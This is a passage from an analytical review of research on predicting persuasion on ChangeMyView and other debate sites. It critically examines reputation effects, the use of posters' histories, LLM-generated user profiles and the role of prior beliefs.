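Restricting the data to comments that the poster answered does not solve this problem. Suppose posters answer newcomers only when the argument is strong, but answer veterans because of their delta totals. The remaining newcomers then have unusually good arguments, so comparing them with the remaining veterans would understate the effect of reputation.

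### An instrument from past competition

In *Influence via Ethos* (2020), Manzoor, Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of reputation with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Their instrument is how early a challenger arrived in past discussions. Late arrivals win fewer deltas, so two equally able people can have different totals because one usually arrived later.

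Suppose one group of challengers usually arrived early in past debates and now has two more deltas per person than an equally able group that arrived late. If the first group persuades 3.7% of posters today and the second 3.5%, dividing the difference of 0.2 percentage points by two deltas gives an effect of 0.1 points per delta. The estimate is valid only if past arrival affects today's success only through the delta total.

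*Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation* (Manzoor, 2020), a talk on the same research, describes the method and the data, which cover 1,026,201 "debates" between March 2013 and October 2019. Each debate is one challenger's attempt to persuade one poster. There were 143,891 challengers, and 3.5% of the debates ended in a delta. Reputation is the number of posters the challenger had already persuaded. Across debates, its mean was 15.9 and its median was 1.

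The model is

success = β₁ × reputation + β₂ × skill + β₃ × position + g(post, text) + error.

Skill is the percentage of earlier debates that the challenger won, and position is their place in the order of challengers on the current post. Including position matters because challengers who usually arrive early may do so again. The function g is what the post and the words of the response contribute to success.

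The team estimated g with double machine learning. They trained neural networks on one part of the data to predict success, reputation, skill, position and average past position from the post and the response's words. In the rest of the data, they subtracted these predictions from the actual values and ran the instrumental-variable analysis on the remainders. If early arrivers write differently, for example, this step should remove the difference.

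Manzoor and colleagues found that ten additional reputation points raise the chance of success by 31% relative to the forum's average, the same figure as in the published version of *Influence via Ethos* in *Management Science*. The talk gives 26%, or 0.91 percentage points, which would raise a 3.5% chance to about 4.4%. The estimated share of persuasion due to reputation rather than skill was somewhat larger for long responses than for short ones. The researchers attribute this to posters relying on reputation as a shortcut when an argument takes more effort to read.

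### Do the assumptions hold?

Past position clearly predicts reputation. The usual test of an instrument's strength gave a value above 3,000, and economists often treat 10 as the minimum. But a difference of one place in average past position went with a difference of only about 0.18 deltas. A ten-delta difference would therefore correspond to about 55 places, while the median past position was 7.5. The headline figure, which is for a ten-delta difference, thus extrapolates well beyond the differences in reputation that the instrument usually produces.

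No test can confirm that past position affects today's success only through reputation. People who usually arrive early may spend more time online and so be available when the poster replies, while those who usually arrive late may prefer crowded discussions and argue differently as a result. Together, the talk's figures give a difference of only about 0.2 percentage points in success for a one-standard-deviation difference in past position (13 places), so another influence of that size could account for the whole estimate.

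The text controls are meant to capture such influences, but they seem to have captured little. The network that predicted past position had a typical error of 13.2 places on the data used for the final analysis, while guessing the average every time would give an error of about 13.0. The network that predicted success was barely better than a constant forecast of 3.5%. The networks probably failed to learn some of what the model needed to remove, including differences between posts. A lack of useful information in the inputs is a less likely explanation, because more than three quarters of posts produced no delta at all, so the identity of the post should have helped.

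Holding skill constant creates another difficulty, because past position was chosen for its effect on the success rate, which is how the model measures skill. Arriving late lowers that rate, but the model now holds it constant. Reputation is roughly the past success rate multiplied by the number of past debates, so challengers with equal skill differ in reputation mainly because some have debated more. For example, a person with 10 deltas from 200 debates and a person with 20 from 400 both have a skill of 5%. Much of the remaining link between past position and reputation therefore probably comes from how often people debate, and frequent debaters may differ from others in many ways.

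### Other ways to compare challengers

The matched pairs described earlier hold the post and the poster constant, but not the challenger. If a veteran's argument beats a newcomer's, the reason could be the wording, the veteran's knowledge, the fact that the veteran replied earlier, or the veteran's visible delta count.

A regression can instead give each author their own intercept, a personal baseline for success. It then compares each person's debates with one another, which removes any advantage that stays constant, such as general knowledge or writing talent, but not advantages that change from one debate to the next. For example, *ARGUS* adjusted for individual commenters when it studied storytelling, but people may tell stories mainly on subjects they know from experience, where they would argue better even without a story.

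To check whether challengers learn from practice, Manzoor ran a regression on 947,181 debates with author intercepts and adjustments for position and calendar month. Having challenged 1,000 more posts was associated with a change of only about 0.1 percentage points in success. Manzoor treats this as support for the assumption that challengers do not become more persuasive with experience. If they did, the reputation effect estimated in the main analysis might reflect experience instead.

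But the result is also hard to reconcile with the estimated reputation effect. At the forum's average success rate, 1,000 debates would earn a challenger about 35 deltas. By the talk's estimate, those deltas should raise the chance of success by about 3.2 percentage points, even if the challenger learned nothing. Almost all of that gain would have to be cancelled by something else. Challengers might move to harder posts, which this regression does not adjust for, or put in less effort over time. The instrumental-variable estimate also applies mainly to people whose reputation depends on past arrival, and the effect could be smaller for others. If these explanations do not account for the difference, the flat success rates that both Tan and colleagues and Manzoor found over challengers' careers suggest that the estimate is too high.

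### Hiding the delta totals

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by hiding some challengers' delta totals at random. Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022), in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, did this on the forum from 27 December 2020 to 5 March 2021. They had the moderators' consent and a university ethics board's approval, but did not ask users for consent. They hid the totals of a randomly chosen half of the 19,965 challengers with at least one delta, so that these people looked like challengers who had never won one. The forum's software restored a total whenever its owner won another delta, so the team ran a script every minute to remove the totals again.

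Hiding the total made almost no difference on average across all challengers (−0.06 percentage points), but the results varied with the size of the total. The last column shows the effect implied by the talk's estimate of 0.91 points per ten deltas if reputation worked entirely through the displayed number.

| Deltas before the experiment | Challengers | Effect of hiding the total, in percentage points | p-value | Implied by the 2020 estimate |
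|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 18,892 | −0.09 | 0.56 | −0.1 to −0.8 |
| 10–39 | 844 | +1.20 | 0.010 | −0.9 to −3.5 |
| 40 or more | 229 | −2.32 | 0.043 | −3.6 or lower |

The middle group's results contradict the idea that each extra delta helps, because these challengers did better when they appeared to have none. Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery suggest that posters notice totals of this size but view them negatively. They also found that posters countered more parts of an argument when they could see that its author had fewer than 40 deltas, which supports this explanation. For challengers with 100 or more, hiding the total lowered success by 2.4 points, while the 2020 estimate would imply a drop of at least 9 points.

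The evidence for these opposite effects is not strong. The researchers randomized within seven bands of delta totals and combined the bands into three groups after seeing how the results differed. In the original bands, only two effects had p-values below 0.05 (0.036 and 0.019), and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for seven tests. The finding that wordy challengers benefit most from a visible total comes from the top band, which had just 72 people.

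The paper describes the middle group's gain as an 84% increase, which implies an average success rate of about 1.4% for those whose totals stayed visible. But challengers in this group changed 388 views in 6,662 attempts, or 5.8%. The 1.4% average may count people who answered no posts during the experiment as having a success rate of zero. If so, part of the gain could come from more people with hidden totals taking part, rather than from posters finding them more persuasive.

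Challengers can also affect one another, although the analysis assumes they do not. The 229 people with 40 or more deltas made about a quarter of all the attempts in the experiment. If hiding a veteran's total leads the poster to pay more attention to another challenger on the same post, that challenger's success rate changes too. The experiment hid totals but not usernames, so a regular's reputation could still have influenced posters who recognized the name.

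## What does the original poster's history add?

The original poster decides whether to award a delta. Their history could show how readily they change their mind or which kinds of argument convince them. A model that identifies open-minded posters can predict who will award a delta to someone. It also needs information about how a poster responds to particular arguments to predict which of ten comments will earn the delta.

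### Interests, beliefs and personality

Al-Khatib and colleagues collected the Reddit histories of posters and challengers in their 65,169 discussions and used them to estimate each person's interests, beliefs and personality.

The researchers measured interests by the share of a person's posts in each subreddit, giving less weight to subreddits that many people use. Suppose that out of 100,000 people, 80,000 have posted in AskReddit and 1,000 in a subreddit about Christianity. The weights are then ln(100,000/80,000) = 0.22 and ln(100,000/1,000) = 4.6, so a post in the Christianity subreddit counts about 20 times as much as one in AskReddit. They grouped about a million subreddits into 720 categories and compressed each person's scores into five numbers.

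To estimate beliefs, they found sentences that mention a subject with its own Wikipedia article and scored how positive or negative the wording was. They treated the median score for each subject as the person's stance on it. This can get the stance wrong, because someone who supports legal abortion may write that banning abortion is cruel, and the negative wording would count as opposition to abortion.

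They estimated personality traits such as agreeableness with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that sorts words into psychological categories. They ran it on the first 1,000 words each person had written on Reddit. That is only a few long comments, which some people may have written years before the discussion.

The researchers tested these features with logistic regression on the single-comment and post-only tasks. For single comments, they used features of both the challenger and the poster. Where possible, they matched each winning comment with a losing one of similar length from the same discussion, so about half of the 3,554 test comments had a delta. For the post-only task, they used only features of the post and its author.

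| Features | Single comment, accuracy | Post only, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (bag of words) | 57.7% | 0.52 |
| Interests | 58.9% | – |
| Beliefs | 58.6% | – |
| Personality | 60.5% | 0.62 |
| All features | 61.1% | 0.60 |

In the single-comment task, personality features scored about three points higher than wording features. Interests and beliefs may have added nothing, since each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

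Even the gain from personality features provides little information about the poster. Matched winning and losing comments reply to the same poster, so a logistic regression cannot use the poster's traits alone to tell them apart. Most of the gain must come from the challenger's features or from the challenger's similarity to the poster, and some of it could reflect the challenger's skill or reputation.

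On the 2016 corpus, personality features scored 61.8% and wording features 60.4%, a difference too small to show which is better with 840 test comments. Al-Khatib and colleagues also list 70% for Tan and colleagues' word-overlap features on that corpus, but that figure seems to come from the original test on pairs with whole lines of argument, which is an easier task.

The post-only task is a better test of the poster's history. On the new corpus, personality features alone had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the wording of the post. On the 2016 corpus, the figures were 0.64 and 0.56. A poster's first thousand words on Reddit, on any subject, predicted a delta better than the post in which they explained their view. An AUC of 0.62 is still low, and combining all the features lowered the AUC to 0.60 on the new corpus and 0.55 on the 2016 corpus. The model may have had too few posts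 to learn from so many features.

No single trait explains the result. Among the five broad traits that psychologists commonly use, agreeableness correlated most strongly with the outcome, at only 0.075. Al-Khatib and colleagues infer that only a "complex interplay" of traits predicts resistance, but a simpler explanation is that many weak signals add up. Logistic regression sums weighted features, so it cannot detect an interplay unless researchers supply it as a feature.

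The model might also have learned to identify individual posters. The corpus seems to have 28,722 original posters, with an average of more than two discussions each. The paper's table labels this figure as posts, but the matching figure for the 2016 corpus is the number of original posters. Because the personality features come from a person's first 1,000 words, they are the same for every discussion that person starts. This could inflate the score if some posters appear in both the training and held-out sets.

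The two sets also have different base rates. About 67% of the held-out posts led to a delta, compared with 34% of the training posts, unless the paper's table swaps the labels. This difference alone would not raise the AUC, which does not depend on the base rate.

### Writing a profile of the poster

Counting words cannot show what someone thinks about the subject of a post. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Personalized Persuasiveness Prediction via Context-Aware User Profiling*, use language models to search a poster's history and describe the person in words. This is a version of the study that Park and colleagues published as *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*. Their system works in four steps:

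1. A query generator reads the post and writes a search query about the poster. For a post on healthcare policy, it might ask whether the poster puts individual autonomy above collective benefit.
2. A search program retrieves the past posts and comments whose meaning is closest to the query.
3. A profiler summarizes these records in a few bullet points, focusing on what might help change the poster's mind about this post.
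4. A predictor receives the post, one comment and the profile, then answers "yes" or "no" in the role of the poster.

The researchers train versions of Llama-3.1-8B as the query generator and the profiler, but use an unmodified language model as the predictor. In one example, the poster doubts the advice to "be yourself". The profile describes someone who values self-restraint, distrusts simple or absolute advice, and may be open to considering how individual actions affect the greater good.

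### Training on prediction success

Nobody knows what an ideal profile would contain, so Park and colleagues train the profiler on the predictor's results. The profiler writes 16 profiles from the same randomly chosen records. The predictor judges the comments on the post using each profile in turn, and the researchers calculate an F1 score for each. They pair the four best profiles with the four worst, keeping only pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.05.

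They then use direct preference optimization, a training method that makes the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. It minimizes

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(w) / P₀(w)) − ln(P(l) / P₀(l))]),

where w is the better profile and l the worse one. P is the probability that the profiler writes a given profile, P₀ is that probability before training, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and β is 0.1. The loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better profile and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

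To train the query generator, the researchers first estimate how useful each of a poster's past posts and comments is. They randomly divide these records into groups of five, doing this three times, and have the profiler write three profiles from each group. Each record therefore contributes to nine profiles, and the F1 scores of those profiles determine the record's usefulness score.

For each post, the query generator writes a question about something the post does not reveal, such as the poster's values. It then writes 16 possible search queries based on the question and the post. The researchers train the generator to prefer queries that retrieve high-scoring records.

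The usefulness scores depend heavily on which model makes the predictions. When Park and colleagues ranked records by their usefulness to three predictors, the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.005 and 0.083. They conclude that different records help different models and that each model needs its own search system.

Noise could also explain part of the disagreement, because each record shares every profile with four others. But only 8% of queries switched between good and bad when the researchers used ten rounds of grouping instead of three, so the scores are probably not just noise. A comment that clearly shows what persuades someone should be useful to more than one model, so the lack of agreement suggests that the system is partly learning what each predictor responds to.

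### Do the profiles improve predictions?

The table gives F1 first and AUC second. The demographic profiles use the same retrieved records as the trained profiles.

| Information about the poster | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.346 / 0.568 | 0.328 / 0.654 | 0.253 / 0.642 |
| Demographic profile | 0.347 / 0.585 | 0.384 / 0.657 | 0.077 / 0.623 |
| Generic summary of the whole history | 0.324 / 0.597 | 0.406 / 0.662 | 0.113 / 0.621 |
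| Retrieved records without a profile | 0.295 / 0.542 | 0.418 / 0.664 | 0.132 / 0.631 |
| Latest 500 records | 0.262 / – | 0.261 / – | 0.104 / – |
| Trained profile | 0.400 / 0.616 | 0.466 / 0.683 | 0.279 / 0.630 |

Every predictor had its highest F1 with trained profiles. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 improved the most, from 0.328 to 0.466, but its AUC rose only from 0.654 to 0.683. GPT-4o mini's F1 rose slightly, while its AUC fell.

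F1 can improve this much with almost no change in ranking if a model predicts a delta for more comments. Suppose 250 of 1,000 comments have a delta, and the model's scores for comments with and without one form bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.65. With a strict cutoff, the model predicts a delta for 58 comments that have one and 75 that don't, for an F1 of 0.30. Loosening the cutoff doesn't change the ranking, but it raises those counts to 154 and 300, and F1 to 0.44.

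Under the same assumption, a model with an AUC of 0.683 could reach an F1 of 0.466 only if about a quarter or more of the scored comments had a delta, unless the researchers averaged F1 over posts. If 25% had a delta, answering "yes" for every comment would give an F1 of 0.40, the same as Llama-3.1-8B achieved with a trained profile.

The profiles could well make the predictor more likely to predict "yes". Every example profile that Park and colleagues print describes the poster as open to something, such as reconsidering past decisions or exploring alternative solutions. Every post in the data has at least one comment with a delta, so training that rewards F1 could lead the profiler to describe people as persuadable. That would improve F1 if the predictor predicts "no" too often, but it wouldn't help the predictor distinguish persuasive arguments from unpersuasive ones.

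The researchers also tried GPT-5 as the predictor, using the query generator and profiler they had trained for GPT-4o mini. F1 rose from 0.372 to 0.379. They call this gain a "conservative lower bound", because retraining both for GPT-5 would probably help more. They may be right, but a gain of 0.007 on a test this small could easily be chance, and they give no AUC for this experiment.

### Which uses of history failed?

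Demographic profiles had little effect on ranking, changing AUC by less than 0.02 in either direction, but they reduced GPT-4o mini's F1 from 0.253 to 0.077. A model with an F1 this low and an AUC of 0.62 can still rank comments moderately well, but it almost never outputs "yes".

Generic summaries had a similar effect on GPT-4o mini. Park and colleagues adapted three existing methods for comparison. The one in the table summarizes a poster's whole history in stages and takes about 13 times as much computation as their own system. For Llama-3.3-70B, it raised F1 to 0.406 and AUC to 0.662, only about 0.02 below the trained profile's AUC.

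Llama-3.3-70B's F1 fell as it was given more raw records, from 0.370 with the latest ten to 0.261 with the latest 500. The two smaller predictors did worse with raw records than with no history at every length tested. Park and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant material that hides the useful information. But long inputs may also have made the models answer "no" more often, and there are no AUC scores for these tests to help check this.

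Even without careful selection of records, an untrained profiler's summary of a random sample of the poster's writing produced almost half of the improvement in AUC with Llama-3.3-70B. This setup reached an F1 of 0.398 and an AUC of 0.667. Training the profiler raised these to 0.430 and 0.672, and adding the trained query generator raised them to 0.466 and 0.683.

### How reliable are the gains?

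The test set has only 168 posts. Even if all the comments were independent, each AUC would have a margin of error of about 0.03, as large as Llama-3.3-70B's gain. Comparing two methods on the same comments is more precise than this margin suggests, but comments to the same poster are not independent, which reduces the precision.

This version of the study also repeats the poster counts discussed earlier, which suggest that the validation and test posts come from the same 69 people. If so, these people wrote 335 posts, almost five each, while the training posters wrote about one each, and the test covers a small group of unusually frequent posters.

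The study's analysis of what a profile should contain uses even less data. The researchers divided the posts into six types and checked whether profiles improved when they contained more about values, emotions, reasoning, personality or interests. None of these categories helped for every type of post.

The paper explains why some profiles made predictions worse by pointing to posts on non-political, non-moral topics that interpret something rather than evaluate it. Profiles that failed on these posts contained on average two fewer items about interests and one fewer about personality. But all the averages for this type of post are whole numbers, which suggests that the example may be a single post.

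The method also improved predictions on two datasets from outside the forum. On a survey where the model predicts some of a person's answers from the others, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 53.1%. An existing method that searches and summarizes records reached 52.4%, so the trained system was only slightly better than that method on the survey.

### Does it have to be the poster's own history?

Ranking comments on a single post avoids the cutoff problem and prevents a model from gaining an advantage by recognizing people who award deltas easily. Zhang and colleagues give a model a post and ten replies, one of which won a delta, and ask it to find that reply. A model guessing at random would put the winner in its top three 30% of the time.

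Adding the poster's three most recent discussions to the prompt barely helped. Qwen2.5-14B ranked the winner in its top three 41% of the time without them and 43% with them. Training a small set of additional weights for each poster, using that person's past discussions and the deltas they had awarded, raised the figure to 51%. Training the model to reason about the poster's preferences before answering brought it to 52%.

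With 133 test cases, each of these scores has a margin of error of about eight points. The researchers also kept only cases that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B usually got wrong without history. This lowers the starting scores of those two models, so almost any change could make them look better. Qwen2.5-14B was not used for selection, though it belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-7B.

A model trained on a person's past deltas could learn what wins deltas from anyone, not just from that person. Winning replies average 200 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 106 for losing ones, so a model could improve just by learning to prefer longer replies. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the history itself mattered by replacing each poster's profile and trained weights with someone else's.

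Scores were highest when the model was given the poster's own history. They fell most when that history was replaced with one from someone with a similar posting history, and less when it was replaced with one from someone very different. The researchers suggest that a similar person's history leads the model to apply the wrong preferences with confidence, while a very different person's history has less influence on its answer.

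This is the best evidence among these studies that a model can learn what persuades a particular person. But the model did better than the version without history even when it was given a very different person's history, so part of the gain was not specific to the poster. The same swap could test the profiles of Park and colleagues. If a stranger's profile improved F1 as much as the poster's own, the profiles would mainly be changing how often the predictor answers "yes".

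### Following a poster over time

*LiFT* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to detect changes in a series of texts. The training data are counseling conversations, Twitter discussions of rumors, and posts from people writing about their mental health. Each example separates the current text from earlier ones and marks how long ago each earlier text came in the sequence. The examples become longer and harder as training continues, and the models are also trained to predict the label from the earlier texts alone. The researchers then test the models on ChangeMyView data, which they did not use for training.

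They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for cases with and without a delta. A model that always answers "no" would score between 0.46 and 0.49, depending on which of the paper's figures for how often deltas occur is right. The scores below are for prompts with either zero or three solved examples.

| Model | Before training, 0 / 3 examples | After training, 0 / 3 examples |
|---|---|---|
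| OLMo-1B | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.40 / 0.39 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.51 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.74 |

Before training, OLMo-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did no better than always answering "no", but they did clearly better afterward. The largest model scored highest but gained little.

It is hard to tell what history the models received, because Ali and colleagues describe it as the author's earlier contributions on the same topic in one table, a discussion thread in the main text, and a series of conversations by the same user in the prompt. Their data contain 48,570 replies in 9,456 timelines, each for one author and topic. They cite Zhang and colleagues as their source, but Zhang and colleagues' final dataset has only 41 posters and about 14,000 replies, so the "authors" may include many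 people outside it.

The prompt also makes it unclear whether the models are predicting persuasion or recognizing it afterward. The models must judge whether the final conversation changed the poster's view, and the prompt lists concessions, acknowledgments and explicit reconsideration as evidence. If the conversation includes the poster's response, a model could just look for the poster's concession. If it includes only the challenger's reply, as in the data of Zhang and colleagues, it is unlikely to contain any of this evidence.

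The study compares different sources of history but does not test the models on ChangeMyView without any history, so it cannot show how much a poster's history adds. It does show that special training helps on this task. The researchers also tested whether the order of earlier texts matters inside OLMo-7B. They inserted the model's internal representations of a shuffled history while it processed the history in its original order. This made its predictions worse, but they tested it only on the mental health data.

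It is also unclear what produced the training gains. For OLMo-7B, removing any one of three components (the information about timing, the gradual increase in difficulty or the objective based on earlier texts) reduced macro-F1 on ChangeMyView from about 0.61 to about 0.50, roughly what ordinary training on the same examples achieved. The components might work only in combination, but Ali and colleagues trained each version once, so the full version's higher score could also be partly due to chance. Removing the same components from Llama-3.1-8B had smaller effects.

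## Which context helps more: the thread, same-topic history or other-topic history?

In the one direct comparison on ChangeMyView, language models predicted deltas better from a profile of the original poster than from the earlier comments in the thread, but the design favored the profile. None of the studies covered here compares same-topic and other-topic history on the same comments. Evidence from other sites suggests that a listener's beliefs can matter a great deal, but it comes mostly from onlookers choosing between two debaters.

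### What each source could reveal

Suppose a poster argues that their city should close its center to private cars. A challenger replies that people who can't walk far would lose access, and gives figures from a city that solved this with permits. A model has to predict whether this comment earns a delta, and it could draw on three sources:

- **The thread.** Two comments earlier, the poster wrote, "I could live with exemptions if someone enforced them."
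- **Same-topic history.** For three years, the poster has argued in a cycling subreddit for a total ban, and once complained that exemptions ruin such plans.
- **Other-topic history.** In subreddits about cooking and home repair, the poster often asks for evidence and thanks people who correct them with figures.

The thread shows where the argument stands, and here it suggests that the poster is close to conceding. The cycling comments show a prior commitment and an objection the poster has already considered, which both make a delta less likely. The cooking and repair comments show that the poster tends to reason from figures, which favors this comment because it contains them.

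Each source can also be missing or useless. A top-level comment has no earlier thread, many posters have never written about the subject before, and a habit from a cooking forum may not carry over to politics. Same-topic history may repeat the view the poster has just explained at length.

### The profile against the thread

Park and colleagues compared the thread with their trained user profiles on test comments from exchanges with several turns. The model received the profile, the earlier comments in the thread, or both. The scores are F1:

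| Information | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread | 0.239 | 0.268 | 0.144 |
| Profile | 0.361 | 0.376 | 0.205 |
| Profile and thread | 0.319 | 0.361 | 0.221 |

The profile alone beat the thread alone for all three models. Adding the thread to the profile raised F1 only for GPT-4o mini, by 0.016, and lowered it by 0.043 for the smaller Llama model and by 0.014 for the larger one. Park and colleagues call the two sources "complementary" because adding the profile to the thread raised every score, but that result doesn't show that the thread improves predictions made from the profile.

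The thread may have done badly because Park and colleagues pasted it in unedited, whereas they trained the profiler to write whatever raised the predictor's F1. Unedited history also did badly on the main task. Summarizing the thread with a similarly trained model might have narrowed the gap, and the sequence models described earlier did gain from the conversation when researchers trained them to use it.

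The comparison also has no row for a model that receives neither source, so it can't show whether the thread helped. Every thread score is below the same model's score without history on the main task, but the two tasks use different comments, so this doesn't show that the thread did harm. Park and colleagues don't report AUC for this test, so we also can't rule out that the thread only made the models answer "no" more often.

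The models also received nothing from the discussion's other threads, which the poster may have read.

### Does the history have to be on the same topic?

If same-topic history were the most useful kind, a system should predict better when it builds the profile from records that resemble the post. Park and colleagues tried several ways of choosing records and passed each selection to the same trained profiler. The table gives F1 first and AUC second:

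| Records chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 0.395 / 0.609 | 0.443 / 0.675 | 0.253 / 0.623 |
| Random | 0.386 / 0.611 | 0.430 / 0.672 | 0.248 / 0.625 |
| Most words in common with the post | 0.374 / 0.608 | 0.422 / 0.670 | 0.275 / 0.637 |
| Closest in meaning to the post | 0.355 / 0.603 | 0.445 / 0.680 | 0.244 / 0.635 |

Records that resembled the post were no better overall than recent or random ones. Choosing records by meaning instead of at random changed AUC by at most 0.01, and it made both scores worse for the smaller Llama model.

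This is weak evidence against same-topic history, because the closest records are not necessarily on the same topic. If none of a poster's records concern cars or city planning, a search for the closest five still returns five records about something else. And if a poster writes almost only about city planning, a random sample of their records will be on topic too.

Park and colleagues also checked directly whether useful records share the post's topic, but their descriptions of the result are contradictory. They write in the main text that the lowest-scoring records were more likely than the highest-scoring ones to share the post's topic or type of claim, but in the appendix that the top-ranked records matched the post more closely on both. They give no percentages in the text for either statement and do not mention the conflict, so neither statement can support a conclusion about same-topic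 history.

We would learn little even from a clear result, because the analysis uses only three topics: political, sociomoral and other. A comment about gun control would count as being on the same topic as a post about income tax. Shortening the long validation histories, as described earlier, also leaves fewer unrelated records to compare.

By contrast, in their test on survey answers, the model was right 43.2% of the time when given a random selection of the person's other answers and 49.7% when given the answers closest in meaning to the question. The published accuracies are consistent with a test of 147 questions, so the model got fewer than ten more questions right with the similar answers. If this gain is real, topic may matter more for predicting what someone thinks than for predicting whether they will change their mind.

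An author's earlier messages can help with stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes something. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) includes a case in which a person's repeated use of pro-choice language in earlier messages makes the stance of an ambiguous message clear. ChangeMyView posts usually don't have this ambiguity because their titles have to state the view.

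*Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) compares an author's other tweets with context specific to the tweet being classified. With the language model Ministral3-14B, the other tweets gave a higher macro-F1 on a Covid dataset (0.645 against 0.570) and about the same on a second dataset (0.601 against 0.583). They gave a lower score on a third (0.235 against 0.308), but scores there varied too much between runs to show a difference. Combining all the available context gave the best score on the Covid data but not on the second dataset. Which context helps more therefore seems to depend on the data, even in this simpler task.

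### Invented listeners on Kialo

Conversation context did better on Kialo, a site where people attach claims for or against other claims and readers vote on each claim's impact. Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Knowledge-Aligned Prompt Tuning Method for Online Debate*, predicted whether readers would rate a claim as having no impact, medium impact or high impact. They compared the preceding claims with descriptions of imaginary audience members, such as a computer science professor and a self-taught programmer for a debate about C++. The scores are macro-F1:

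| Input | PersonaPrompt | BERT | Flan-T5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.563 | 0.515 | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| With preceding claims | 0.593 | 0.560 | 0.585 | 0.353 |
| With imaginary audience | 0.602 | 0.536 | 0.556 | 0.284 |
| With both | 0.628 | 0.573 | 0.601 | 0.366 |

(PersonaPrompt is the researchers' own method. They trained every model in the table except ChatGPT on the task.)

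The preceding claims helped three of the four models more than the imaginary audience did, and all four did best with both. The two sources complemented each other, whereas the thread and the profile mostly did not in the test by Park and colleagues.

But the audience descriptions contain no information about the people who voted. ChatGPT wrote them from the claim and the ones before it, so they can contain some of the conversation even when the model doesn't receive it directly. Each description of an imaginary person also includes an argument about the claim, which Chan and colleagues found to be the most useful part. The gain could come entirely from this extra discussion rather than from knowledge of the audience.

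### Declared beliefs on Debate.org

Debate.org has data on listeners' stated beliefs, which Kialo and ChangeMyView lack. Users can list their politics and religion in a profile and mark themselves for or against a set of controversial "big issues". When they vote on a debate, they record which side they agreed with before and after it. They also award points for conduct, spelling, sources and convincing arguments.

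*Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2018) used these profiles in two prediction tasks. The first was to predict which debater had convinced a voter. It used debates between people of different religious outlooks, such as an atheist and a Christian, and included only voters who shared one of those outlooks and changed their stance. The second was to predict which debater received more of a voter's points. It used debates between a liberal and a conservative, and included liberal and conservative voters whether or not they had changed their stance.

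| Prediction | Always the more common side | Voter's beliefs | Language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed the voter's mind, religious debates | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Who changed the voter's mind, all topics | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.7% |
| Who got more points, political debates | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.8% |
| Who got more points, all topics | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% | 75.2% |

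Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language. Their results for the points voters awarded strongly support this, but a voter can give more points to a debater they already agreed with. When the task required a voter to change their mind, beliefs and language were equally useful in religious debates and only two percentage points apart across all topics.

Having several voters per debate also limits how accurately a model can predict votes from language alone. A model that uses only the debate's text must make the same prediction for every voter. If three of four voters prefer one debater, it can be right about at most three of them. Durmus and Cardie calculated that this limits language-only accuracy to 75.4% in political debates, below the 80.4% achieved using voters' declared politics.

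### Undecided voters

*Persuasion of the Undecided* (Longpré, Durmus and Cardie, 2019) restricted the same data to voters who ended up favoring a side they had not favored before. It used 4,360 votes from people who had been undecided and 2,642 from people who had switched sides. The models predicted which side had convinced each voter.

| Features | Undecided before | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|
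| Always the more common side | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| Voter's profile and voting record | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Language | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| Both | 69.0% | 67.2% |

Here language was clearly more useful than information about the listener. Longpré and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Durmus and Cardie's because they used debates on all topics, while Durmus and Cardie used political and religious debates. But Durmus and Cardie also tested all topics, and the voters' beliefs were still more useful than language.

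The choice of debates may explain more. Durmus and Cardie kept only debates in which the two debaters had different declared ideologies and the voter shared one of them, so a match always pointed to one side. Longpré and colleagues do not describe this restriction. In their data, a voter could share an ideology with both debaters or neither, in which case ideology would not point to either side.

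Adding listener information to language features improved accuracy by two points for undecided voters and by half a point for those who switched. The most useful listener feature was how closely the voter's positions on the big issues matched each debater's. Most of these issues are not the topic of a given debate, so this is mainly other-topic information. It seems to help predict which side an undecided voter will choose.

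Longpré and colleagues also measured how often each voter had changed their stance in other debates. Removing this feature from the listener model lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. But every voter in the data had been persuaded by one side, so knowing how readily they changed their minds could do little to help the model predict which side. The feature might be much more useful on ChangeMyView, where the question is whether persuasion happens at all.

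### Opinions on related topics

Opinions on one subject can reveal opinions on another. Durmus and Cardie used people's positions on the big issues to tell liberals from conservatives correctly 92% of the time, and atheists from Christians 83% of the time. Other-topic history could therefore indicate where someone stands on a subject they have never mentioned.

Zhao, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Topic Relatedness for Argument Persuasion*, built these connections into a model. They represented each issue as a list of numbers and trained the lists so that two issues were close together if the same users tended to support both or oppose both. Some of the resulting pairs are obvious, such as welfare and the minimum wage. Less obviously, environmental protection was as close to abortion as to global warming. The researchers represented users' politics, religion and other traits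 in a similar way, based on the positions that usually go with them.

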